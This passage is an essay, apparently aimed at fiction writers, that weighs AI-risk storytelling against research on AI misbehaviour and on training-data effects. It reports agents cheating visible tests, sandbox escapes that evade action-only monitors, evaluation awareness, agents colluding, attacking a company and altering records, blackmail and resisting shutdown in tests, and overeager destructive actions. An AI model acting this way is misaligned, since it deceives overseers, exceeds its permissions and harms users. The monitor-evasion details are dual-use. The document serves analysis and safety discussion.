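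*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how such behaviour spreads, using six models and 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

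A writer could use these results to make a crisis grow without making any machine smarter. One agent takes a shortcut, and others see it. By the time a supervisor catches the first agent, the supervisor has already left the evidence where the others can learn from it.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 changes the rating from "very low" to "low" and cites the incidents as the reason. Anthropic still released the models, and a novelist could give that decision to a sympathetic character, in a scene where people argue over a draft about whether anybody will notice the new wording.

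### Does the machine know it is being watched?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) reported that Anthropic, based on controlled tests, found the model less likely than earlier versions to leave its sandbox, the closed environment in which testers run a model.

A month later, AISI published a much more alarming result for the same model. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, explains that researchers asked models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safety protections switched off.

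The two results are compatible, because Anthropic measured how often the model went outside its limits and AISI measured how well it did so when told to. Writers tend to treat these as the same thing. The model was the most capable in the study at escaping, but it refused to try in 64% of runs. It escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it did try, or about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45).

The reassuring result may be misleading too. According to 凤凰网, AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and Anthropic's tests would then make it look safer than it is.

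It is unclear how much models' suspicion that they are being tested changes their behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) looked at Anthropic's own audits, in which investigators examine a model's internal activity as well as its words. The investigators found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says very little about which way the choices changed, or by how much.

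This is the closest current evidence to the treacherous turn on Bard's list, but it supports only the first half, in which the AI behaves well. A model can notice a test and adjust its behaviour without having any plan for later, much as a driver slows down near a speed camera, so a writer who wants a full treacherous turn still has to invent the plan.

### What happens in ordinary use

Most people use AI outside a sandbox, and the evidence about how it behaves there is weaker. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected complaints about misbehaving agents from GitHub, Hacker News and other public forums. Its front page, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 of them. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified the events. The collection also draws only on people who had something to complain about, so it can't show how common misbehaviour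 is.

The reports do give an idea of what misbehaviour looks like on an ordinary day. The largest category, at 43.4%, is overeagerness, when an agent does more than its user asked for. Destructive actions make up 17.2%. About 79% of the reports describe negligible harm or a minor, recoverable loss, and 3.4% describe severe harm. Only 24 of the 3,607 reports involve an agent modifying itself, as AIs in films often do.

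METR keeps a smaller and stricter catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR's staff score each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its job, and 25 of the cases involve both. That is a high share, but a catalogue of serious cases will naturally include more of those in which the agent hid something.

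A film about ordinary use in 2026 would therefore be mostly a comedy about agents tidying up things that nobody wanted tidied. Nearly all the frightening material comes from tests, including tests that leaked. It is still relevant to a story set a few years later, when more people may have given agents the kind of access that testers gave them in 2026.

### Details a screenwriter might not invent

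AIs in films usually keep their reasoning to themselves or reveal it in a speech, but many real systems write theirs out in plain English as they work, and the people in charge can read it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one AI monitors another by reading its reasoning along with its actions.

The reasoning that monitors find sometimes sounds almost too human. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's cheating tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Yudkowsky complained in 2001 that the evil AIs in films feel a need to justify themselves. A model trained on human writing can apparently produce the same kind of justification,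 although it does so in working notes not written for an audience. Such notes would give an actor plenty to work with and let a writer show the AI's motive without a speech.

Engineers may not always be able to read an AI's reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, could solve problems that would take a strong maths-competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, found that several of the properties that let people oversee AI were weakening, some of them faster than expected. A story set in 2026 can have engineers reading the AI's written reasoning. In a story set in 2030, the AI might stop writing its reasoning out in the second act, and the engineers would have to decide whether that was a bad sign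 or just meant the model had become more efficient.

Real AI systems can also be clumsy, unlike the genius villains of fiction. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, somebody asks an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. Faisal describes an agent that deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agents in the Hugging Face incident put a lot of research into altering the records of their own work because they thought the scorer would check whether they had solved the problem in the intended way. METR found that the scorer did not check this.

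It also took people a long time to understand what the agents had done. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credit. Unlike the creators in *Colossus*, they could read the messages, but there were 70,000 of them. This would suit a detective story better, and is the kind of monitoring story that Noessel couldn't find.

### The advice, piece by piece

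"Supported" in this table means that real systems have done roughly what the advisers describe, usually in tests. The table omits advice about craft, such as not preaching, because an experiment on a language model can't settle it.

| Advice | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Let the harm come from a flawed goal or instruction | Supported | Agents broke rules, and in a few cases the law, to get a better score |
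| Don't make the machine hate people | Complicated | Most cheating needs no hatred, but training on bad code can produce hostile talk |
| Have it resist being switched off | Complicated | Some models did in tests, and clear instructions nearly always stopped them |
| Do without a robot body | Supported | Agents affected real people and companies through software alone |
| Don't give it human emotions or a human way of thinking | Complicated | Nobody has shown that models have feelings, but their written reasoning includes human-sounding excuses |
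| Let it hide its plans or its strength | Complicated | Agents have denied cheating and tried to alter records, but no test here shows one biding its time for years |
| Give it gaps in its abilities | Supported | The same generation of models can break into a company and misunderstand a scoring system |
| Make the people fallible rather than stupid | Supported | A wrong setting connected a supposed simulation to the internet |
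| Build up slowly, then end suddenly | Untested | The incidents lasted days, and people stopped them |
| Let the machine defeat humanity | Untested | No experiment has come anywhere near it |

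## Does following the advice make a worse story?

A plot can match the behaviour of real AI systems in every detail and still bore an audience. The Quartermaster rewrite no longer has a villain, robots or an explosion, and a producer could fairly ask what will hold people's attention instead. Other critics think the films that the advisers dislike were right, or that stories shouldn't be judged on technical accuracy.

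### An opponent with no feelings

In *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021), Isabella Hermann, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, argues that film-makers start from a human drama rather than from the technology. The drama then calls for certain kinds of AI, such as a robot that can pass for a person or a system that can rule the world. She quotes the director Willi Kubica, who called a learning machine "the perfect thing to have for a story" because a character should learn something along the way. An automated factory with the goal of filling an order doesn't learn anything about itself, and an actor can't do much with it.

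Hermann's main example is Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*. Like Caleb, the employee who comes to test her, the audience has to understand that Ava is a machine and then stop thinking about it. But the plot, in which she makes Caleb fall in love with her, fools him and her creator, and escapes, works whether or not she feels anything. The advisers object to giving a machine human motives, but it can still have human manners. A machine that needs someone to let it out has a good reason to seem lonely. The actor can still play these emotions, as long as the author knows what the machine gains from each display of feeling.

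The agents that attacked Hugging Face produced dialogue of this kind without a screenwriter, and it sounds like a war film even though they were fighting over a test result. Basu (2026), in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, reports that other agents asked one agent to accept "permadeath", while a peer argued that its sacrifice could "save hundreds".

If the machine has no emotions, the audience can be angry with a person instead. The shark in *Jaws* has no grudge against anyone, but the mayor keeps the beaches open because the town lives on its summer visitors. The manager who puts off the safety review could play the same role in the Quartermaster film. The film can also create dread by letting viewers know more than the characters. Once they have seen the readiness score drop every time a unit goes home, a cheerful announcement that half the army will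 stand down becomes frightening. The plot is also ironic, because the army bought the program to keep the country safe, and the program's true reports help cause a war.

Leaving out malice doesn't seem to hurt a story with critics. In Noessel's survey, shows in which the AI is indifferent to humans scored better on average than shows with an evil AI. Still, some stories need a machine with real feelings. The plot of Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* depends on a robot boy's wish for his human mother to love him. The rule against human emotions is good advice when the machine is a threat, but it doesn't help a writer whose machine is a child.

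### The case for Skynet

The blockbuster post's advice to film-makers was to forget *The Terminator* entirely. The journalist Matthew Yglesias thinks this is a mistake. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, he argues that the AI risk in the first two films lies in the nuclear war, which happens offscreen, and has nothing to do with Arnold Schwarzenegger.

In the first *Terminator* film, the defence computers came to see all people as a threat, including the ones on their own side. *Terminator 2* gives more detail. Skynet learns so fast that its operators panic and try to shut it down. It then fires its missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home.

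This is very close to what the advisers ask for. Skynet has a reason to stop people switching it off, the operators have an understandable reason to try, and Skynet gets the Russians to do most of the killing, so it needs no robots until later. Yglesias also likes the third film for showing that sabotage only delayed Skynet. The heroine's plan of attacking one company could not have worked, because an army that fears its rivals will rebuild whatever somebody blows up.

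Yglesias took part of his argument from an Effective Altruism Forum post by the user skluug, who had collected disclaimers people make about *The Terminator*. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, told Yglesias in 2021 that robots with a "deep loathing for humanity" were ridiculous. In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris dismissed machines turning "spontaneously malicious" as a cartoon. Yudkowsky replied that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists for putting a picture of the Terminator on every article.

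Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*, doesn't hate anyone, as skluug points out. It attacks people because they might stop it. The speech comparing humanity to a plague comes from *The Matrix*. In an article saying that an AI disaster would be creepier than *The Terminator*, the journalist Dylan Matthews had described Skynet as something people built on purpose to slaughter other people. A commenter who appears to be Matthews thanked skluug under the post for the correction and said he hadn't seen the film in a while. One of the creepier scenarios in the article came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who has since said that the "influence" his machines seek includes control of the military.

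The researchers have sounder reasons to dislike the comparison with *The Terminator*. Skynet is supposed to be a new order of intelligence, but it fights a roughly fair war and never does anything very clever. skluug accepts this, and says there would be no film if humans stood no chance. On that view, the honest disclaimer would be that real AI could be *worse* than the film. The film also shows one machine becoming dangerous overnight, while some researchers expect people to lose control gradually to many systems.

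skluug suspects that most disclaimers have a simpler cause, which is that people find the film silly and advocates don't want to look silly. Anyone who says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then describes machines wiping out humanity, will leave listeners wondering what they have misunderstood.

The comparison is unlikely to go away in any case. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, points out that history offers very few examples of a new technology threatening to end the world, so experts and the public both borrow from fiction. After the Hugging Face attack, some people in AI safety began to make the comparison themselves. One of them works for an AI safety organisation and had once scoffed at the idea that a model in a test would try to get out. Their forum post, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), describes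 the agents' behaviour as "nascent skynet level".

A bigger problem for Yglesias is that the plot of *The Terminator* may contain the right lesson, but people remember the robot. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction* (Hermann, 2020) cites a survey in which 76% of Germans recognised the name of the Terminator, more than any other fictional AI. R2-D2, the talking car KITT and the android Data were also among the most recognised, but Skynet isn't among the top names Hermann lists.

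Yglesias partly concedes that the comparison with *The Terminator* is apt. He writes a model conversation in which a stranger asks a safety researcher whether the work is "like the Terminator". The researcher says that it basically is, then explains that the worry is Skynet's decision, not androids with shotguns. That works well in conversation, but a film's viewers won't have a researcher there to explain the difference. A screenwriter would do better to show the control room and leave out the androids. The instruction to forget *The Terminator* is therefore wrong, because the film's backstory is one of the most useful models a writer could have.

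### Doom that looks like a screenplay

In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (2024), Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that stories of AI doom show some of the same biases as Hollywood films. His example is *The Imitation Game*, in which Alan Turing and about six colleagues break the German codes after a sudden realisation in a bar. Thousands of people worked at the real Bletchley Park, and progress took months. Lee thinks predictions of doom simplify in the same way, by relying on a single turning point, a single all-powerful machine, and machines that want things as people do.

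*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the American think tank CSIS, suggests that people tell scary stories because they draw a bigger audience than happy ones. That may explain why a prediction spreads, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is true. Lee's claims are more useful because people can now check them.

On turning points, Lee disagreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested that a machine might improve itself into a superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Lee replied that AI was already helping to build AI and nobody had noticed a dramatic moment. Meta used its older models to prepare training data for newer ones, while the number of people it credited rose from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. He expected AI to write at least 80% of the code for new models within a few years, still without a clear moment of takeover.

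Lee was right about the code. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that by May 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude had written 80% of the code it merged. But Lee also expected each generation of technology to make the next only a little easier to build, which looks too cautious. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an 11-week study by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

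One of Lee's readers replied that self-improvement only takes over once AI has replaced the last human bottlenecks. A gradual start fits that view as well as Lee's. Experts disagree about what comes next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, while the science fiction novelist Ramez Naam argues the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). A story that begins slowly now matches the record, but a sudden ending is still a guess.

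Lee's argument against the single machine is that every customer gets a separate copy of an AI, so people could ask one copy for help against another. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his 2025 Understanding AI review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, he argued that the best AI would have to outwit people taking advice from the second-best. He expected rival companies to catch up within months.

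The Hugging Face attack is partly evidence against Lee's view, because having many AIs is a protection only if they don't side with one another. The agents in the attack joined forces when they should have been working separately, and according to Basu none of them told OpenAI. The investigators did use other AIs to work out what had happened, as Lee would expect, but those AIs sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong.

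Rivals will find it harder to catch up if only the leader speeds up. Suppose one company is three months ahead and then doubles its pace while its rival doesn't. After a year, the leader has done 24 months' work at the old pace and the rival has done 12, so the lead is now fifteen months. If both companies double their pace, the lead is still three months' work at the old pace, but the rival can now do that work in six weeks. A story with one dominant machine therefore needs a reason why nobody else speeds up, and secrecy would be a believable one. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

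Lee pointed out that Waymo's self-driving software has no personality and starts afresh after every ride. He saw no reason for a chatbot that helps scientists to form goals of its own, or for anyone to give it the power to break into a data centre. Nobody has found greed or ambition in the Hugging Face agents either, yet they broke into an outside company, often while recognising that this had nothing to do with their assignment. One agent whose computing budget was running out handed its work to a successor. Lee was right that machines don't need human desires, but wrong to find that so reassuring. He and the advisers would both cut scenes that depend on an AI having such desires.

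### Stories with a message

Even an accurate story can be unbearable if the author is trying to teach. The novelist Harms wants authors to raise questions before answering them, and argues that fiction can often change minds more powerfully than non-fiction. In 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, asked for a review of the country's computer security, and heard that the problem was much worse than he thought. The first federal directives and laws against malicious hacking followed. A reader of Harms's essay added that Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary, ordered 100 million vaccine doses instead of 30 million because of the film *Contagion*.

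These cases are striking, but Harms was looking for successes, and he admits that some of the links he draws could be coincidence. *WarGames* is also an awkward example for AI safety writers because the president came away worried about hackers, even though an AI nearly starts a world war in the film.

Another reader agreed with Harms about the power of fiction but thought it worked best when it wasn't openly didactic. The reader contrasted Soviet and Chinese propaganda films, which were terrible or at best cheesy, with American films that won people over by taking a way of life for granted. The reader added that many people find Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel too didactic, and that a fun adventure is hard to write and much harder if it also has to teach endocrinology. The reader also considered bad fiction excruciating, unlike bad non-fiction, which is usually at least readable.

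The same discussion suggests how to avoid this. One reader had known for years that factory farming was bad but did nothing about it until watching *Okja*, a film about a giant pig. Another went through the first five years of Batman comics and found that Batman and Robin are knocked unconscious hundreds of times and then return to action. The comics made head injuries look harmless without any speech about concussion. Harms worries about this kind of background error, such as film silencers that are quieter than real ones.

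A writer can also use background details to convey true ideas. The factory's forty-year supply of conveyor belts shows how a machine might collect resources, without anyone having to say "instrumental convergence". Yglesias would leave all the teaching to journalists. He wants a hit film of Asimov's detective novel *The Caves of Steel* that includes the Three Laws of Robotics, so that journalists can write articles explaining why the laws wouldn't work.

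His plan has a loose precedent. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who credits *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, along with a real comet that struck Jupiter, with helping to win support for asteroid defence. *Armageddon* has an implausible plot, in which oil drillers fly to an asteroid and blow it up, so a film evidently doesn't have to be plausible to be useful. This is a problem for anyone who recommends accuracy as a way to influence the public. The danger of preaching is a good reason to distrust the plan for a blockbuster that frightens people into demanding a law, though it doesn't justify portraying AI less accurately.

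### When the machine stands for something else

Hermann's deeper objection is that science fiction stories are often not about the events they depict. She quotes a reading of HAL as an organisation that can't admit its flaws and blames human error. In *I, Robot*, the computer VIKI decides to sacrifice some people to save humanity, and Hermann takes this as an attack on moral calculations that ignore individuals. The artificial humans of *Blade Runner* show what ruthless capitalism does to people. On this view, whether these machines could exist matters no more than whether the pigs in *Animal Farm* could run a farm.

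In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) argues that literal readings of films like *A.I.* are damaging the world. She sees *A.I.* as a film about a corporation that keeps telling a fairy tale about machines becoming human while the sea rises around it.

But audiences do read these films literally. Chubb and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people judge real intelligent machines against the background of stories about them. Hermann agrees, and quotes a House of Lords committee which thought the public could be forgiven for picturing AI as a humanoid robot. She wants people to become better readers, while the advisers want to inform authors, who are easier to reach because there are far fewer of them.

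Hermann also thinks that talk of autonomous machines distracts from the real risks, such as governments and companies using AI to score and watch people. Those risks remain, but her 2021 claim that machines don't have intentions no longer settles the matter. Whether or not the Hugging Face agents had intentions, they attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Her warning against forgetting the people who build and run these systems has held up better, and it supports the advice to put the company on screen.

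An accurately portrayed machine can also be a metaphor. Quartermaster could stand for any hospital or police force that chases a target and forgets what the target was for. HAL represents a bad organisation well partly because it puts the mission before the crew. Accuracy and metaphor conflict only when the metaphor depends on the machine being a person, as in *Blade Runner*, where the artificial humans are exploited only if they have feelings.

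Hermann's own examples suggest that a story needs to follow the advice only if it is presented as informing the public about real AI. She criticises *The Intelligence Explosion*, a short drama that the Guardian presented in 2017 as raising important questions about AI ethics. A human actor plays the robot, which becomes superintelligent and passes to a higher plane. She objects that a film offered as science communication borrowed clichés from films that weren't. The proposed blockbuster would be offered as a warning about real events, so it should meet the advisers' standards in full. *Blade Runner* was not offered as such a warning, so its writers had no obligation to follow the advice.

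## Could a realistic story teach real AI systems to misbehave?

Novels, scripts, reviews and plot summaries end up in the text that developers use to train language models, and some researchers worry about what the models learn from them. Alignment researcher Alex Turner described this worry in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. Self-fulfilling misalignment means that a model behaves badly because its training text led it to expect bad behaviour from AIs. Turner wanted to avoid "creating evil AI because some folks worried that AI would be evil".

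This concern conflicts with the rest of the advice. Skynet is so unlike a chatbot that a model is unlikely to imitate it. The factory AI works through emails and orders, which is much closer to what real models do. If models do learn to misbehave from stories, the realistic ones the advisers recommend may be the most likely to teach them.

### How a story could affect a model

A model may continue a scene the way similar scenes usually go. Given the emails from the blackmail experiment, for example, it may write what would happen next in a thriller. If so, the wording of the scene triggers the misbehaviour, and the same model should behave better when given the same facts in plainer language. The thriller needn't have an AI in it, since people blackmail each other in plenty of novels. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) describes an effect of this sort, in which models became more cynical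 about fairness and authority when their prompts included long narratives about corrupt institutions.

The other possibility is that a model forms a general idea of AIs from thousands of texts and applies it to itself. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on lines such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When a prompt identified the model as Latent's AI, it answered in German. If models learn treachery this way, plain wording won't prevent it, and the behaviour should change with the amount of text about treacherous AIs in training.

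Anthropic has a theory that Claude is "something like a character in an AI-generated story". As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) explains it, a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and later training builds the assistant from them.

### Dramatic wording and plain wording

In *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*, posted on LessWrong, Mark Keavney proposed a test that is easy to run. A researcher would give a language model a scenario about an imaginary AI that learns its owners will replace it with a newer one that doesn't share its values. The researcher would write the scenario in either dramatic or plain language and ask for either a science fiction story or a realistic prediction, which makes four versions. The researcher would then count how often the imaginary AI sabotages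 its replacement, copies itself or tries to influence the people making the decision.

The important comparison is between the two predictions. If dramatic wording makes the AI more treacherous even in a sober forecast, conventions from fiction have influenced what the model predicts about the real world. More treachery in the stories than in the predictions would show only that the model can reproduce a cliché.

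Keavney ran a preliminary experiment on ChatGPT and Claude. In the discussion that followed, he defended the story-like version because real situations also contain names, personal details and colourful language, but he accepted that measuring real misalignment would have been better than asking for a hypothetical prediction. This is a serious limit, because a model can predict that a character in a thriller will turn to blackmail without resorting to blackmail itself.

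Anthropic studied models that acted instead of predicting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that in tests like the blackmail scenario, Claude "views the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story" and does what it expects an AI in such a story to do. In a related test, about sabotaging cancer research, the researchers changed only the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved quite often when the scenario called it Claude, and much more often when it had a randomly chosen name. The scene was equally dramatic each time, so the difference must come from the character the model was playing. This supports the idea that models learn what AIs are like, though it doesn't show that they learned it from novels.

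### Adding and removing text about AI

The most direct way to find out how text affects a model is to train models from scratch on different text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a filter removed about 9% of the documents, including most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds such as HAL. Others were trained on ordinary text plus machine-written documents about AIs that behaved badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the total and ranged from research papers to science fiction passages and film plots.

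The models then answered 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, inspired by a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Some questions covered the same situations as the added documents and others did not. The table shows how often each model picked the bad option, including after a further round of training in good behaviour:

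| Training text | Same situations | Other situations | Same situations, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AIs added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing text about AI helped, so the model seems to have learned something bad from the ordinary web. But 45% is close to the 50% expected if the model chose the bad option at random. Adding text about good AIs helped far more than removing text about bad ones.

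The 21% is the oddest result, because the model trained on text about treacherous AIs throughout ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. This is mildly reassuring for novelists, since a published novel would normally be scattered through the training text in the same way. However, the same kind of material did lasting harm when it came last.

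These models were answering multiple-choice questions rather than running a business. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about good AIs, another on 230,000 about bad ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in reasoning but not in safety. On the original questions, the version trained on good AIs still did best and the one trained on bad AIs did worst, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, both versions trained on the documents did as well as the third or better, and on tasks for agents the averages hardly differed. The version trained on bad AIs beat the one trained on good AIs on one benchmark of concern for human welfare, but did worse on blackmail. OpenAI tentatively suggests that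 training on documents about misalignment of any sort makes the subject more prominent to a model, which may help it learn from later training.

OpenAI added its documents fairly late in training, and the timing may matter. Minder and colleagues had an AI write short, first-person moral comments and inserted them into about 10% of a model's training documents. In their larger models, comments added from the start reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points more than the same comments added near the end. But Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from late additions, so the effect of timing remains unsettled. None of these experiments used a model as large as the leading ones of late 2026.

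### Does fiction teach better than other text?

In the one comparison that Tice and colleagues made, stories worked much less well than the documents resembling short articles. The 5,219 stories were out of copyright and had been rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The stories may have done worse because most of their words are about plot, scenery and other characters, but the articles also had the advantage of covering the same dangers as the test.

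The idea of adding stories about good AIs to training data began partly as a joke. The AI Futures Project wrote in a post that if bad stories made bad AIs, a few thousand books about good ones would solve alignment. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the post, later announced a $5,000 grant for roughly five thousand novels about AI going well. *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) quotes him as writing, "At the time, I thought I was joking."

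The grant went to Aaron Silverbook, who had asked for about that much in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*. He called his project Hyperstition, a word for an idea that becomes true by spreading. An AI wrote the five thousand novels. A second batch was about angelic creatures, and the experiment involved telling a model that it was one of them. Silverbook's progress report, *Special Persona Training*, says that this worked, but that the stories seemed less effective than dense, repetitive statements that the creatures are always good.

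*Story Imprinting* (2026) has the strongest evidence that fiction can change an assistant. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 very short stories, none involving an AI, in which one person asks another for help. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and then starts giving subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. Afterwards, the model did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users, on subjects the stories had never covered, but never with polite users. When all the training stories were harmless, the rate for rude users was 0.9%.

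Stories can apparently teach a model an attitude even when they convey it only through body language. In another set of stories, the helper's fingers pause at the mention of a spreadsheet, but the advice is still good and the helper never complains. A model trained on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over comforting somebody 16% of the time, compared with 66% for a model trained on stories in which the helper's manner suggested pleasure.

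Models also learned more from characters who resembled them. When helpful and dismissive characters each had a harmless quirk, such as suddenly talking about bees or crows, the model picked up the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive one's in about 10%. By that logic, a helpful AI like Quartermaster would be a worse influence than a hostile one like Skynet. But nobody has tested this with the villains of real novels, and the stories used here had barely any plot.

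### What the laboratories have said

In May 2026, Anthropic blamed the blackmail in its tests on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as Ars Technica reported. Euronews ran the headline *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Kutasov and colleagues are more careful in the technical post. They write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, and they attribute the failure to a gap in Anthropic's own safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, which didn't prepare the model to work as an agent, so it relied on the text it had already learned from.

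Anthropic's main evidence is that training a model on a large set of documents about Claude's principles, with an emphasis on stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This shows that fiction can improve a model, but to show that fiction had caused the misbehaviour, Anthropic would have had to remove the science fiction and train the model again. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, with no stories about AIs, also brought misbehaviour close to zero. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed the blackmail test.

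The clearest case of a published text changing a commercial model involves research transcripts, not fiction. Anthropic's report on Claude 4, quoted in Transformer, says that during training the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research. The likely reason was that its training data included the published transcripts.

A LessWrong critic objected in *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* that this kind of talk pressures people to keep quiet and shifts responsibility from AI companies to those who write about them. The critic argues that if stories about the Terminator did produce a murderous machine and Anthropic built it anyway, Anthropic would still be at fault. That seems right, because a company chooses what its model is trained on and a novelist usually has no say in it.

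### One novel among everything else

In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean". Figures from Tice and colleagues give an idea of how much one novel might matter. They added 5.5 billion tokens about badly behaved AIs, and the rate of bad answers rose by six percentage points. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, so they added roughly 42,000 novels' worth. If every novel contributed equally, one would add about 0.00014 percentage points.

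A famous story influences a model more than its length suggests because reviews, summaries and jokes repeat it. A story's effect also depends on how much other text accompanies it in training. The 100 stories of sabotage in *Story Imprinting* are about as long as one novel in total, and they had a clear effect because the model was trained on them after its main training, with only 5,900 other stories. The developer, rather than the author, decides when a model is trained on a story and what else is in the mix.

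Developers can also filter stories about harmful AIs out of the training data. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the filtered model scored about one point lower on average in tests of general ability, a small drop, at least for a model of that size. Alternatively, according to Transformer, developers can leave the stories in and label them as bad examples. It reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problem texts, whereas a model trained with labels can learn to recognise bad examples that nobody labelled.

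A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article rejected the worry entirely, arguing that a clever AI would work out that staying switched on is useful without reading any novels. That is a good answer for a machine like Russell's coffee robot, but it doesn't explain why Claude behaved better under its own name, when the incentive to misbehave was the same.

The best argument for caution is that the problem could get far worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman, a point that *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) credits to Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. There is plenty of text about helpful chatbots, but most of what a model can read about superintelligence is grim, and no real superintelligence exists to contradict it. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that if its scenario turned out to be eerily accurate, an AI might identify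 with the AI in the scenario rather than with R2-D2, so the risk grows with the quality of a writer's research.

Even so, the case for an author writing the warning is much stronger. The possible harm from a single book is tiny and a developer can prevent it, while readers who understand the danger may press for better safeguards. An expert consulted by the AI Futures Project thought the risk was greater when a text names a specific model, so inventing a name for the machine in a novel is an easy precaution. Detailed accounts of how real companies catch misbehaving models deserve more thought. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, wants developers to keep such material out of training, so that a treacherous model would have to work out the defences for itself and might make mistakes.

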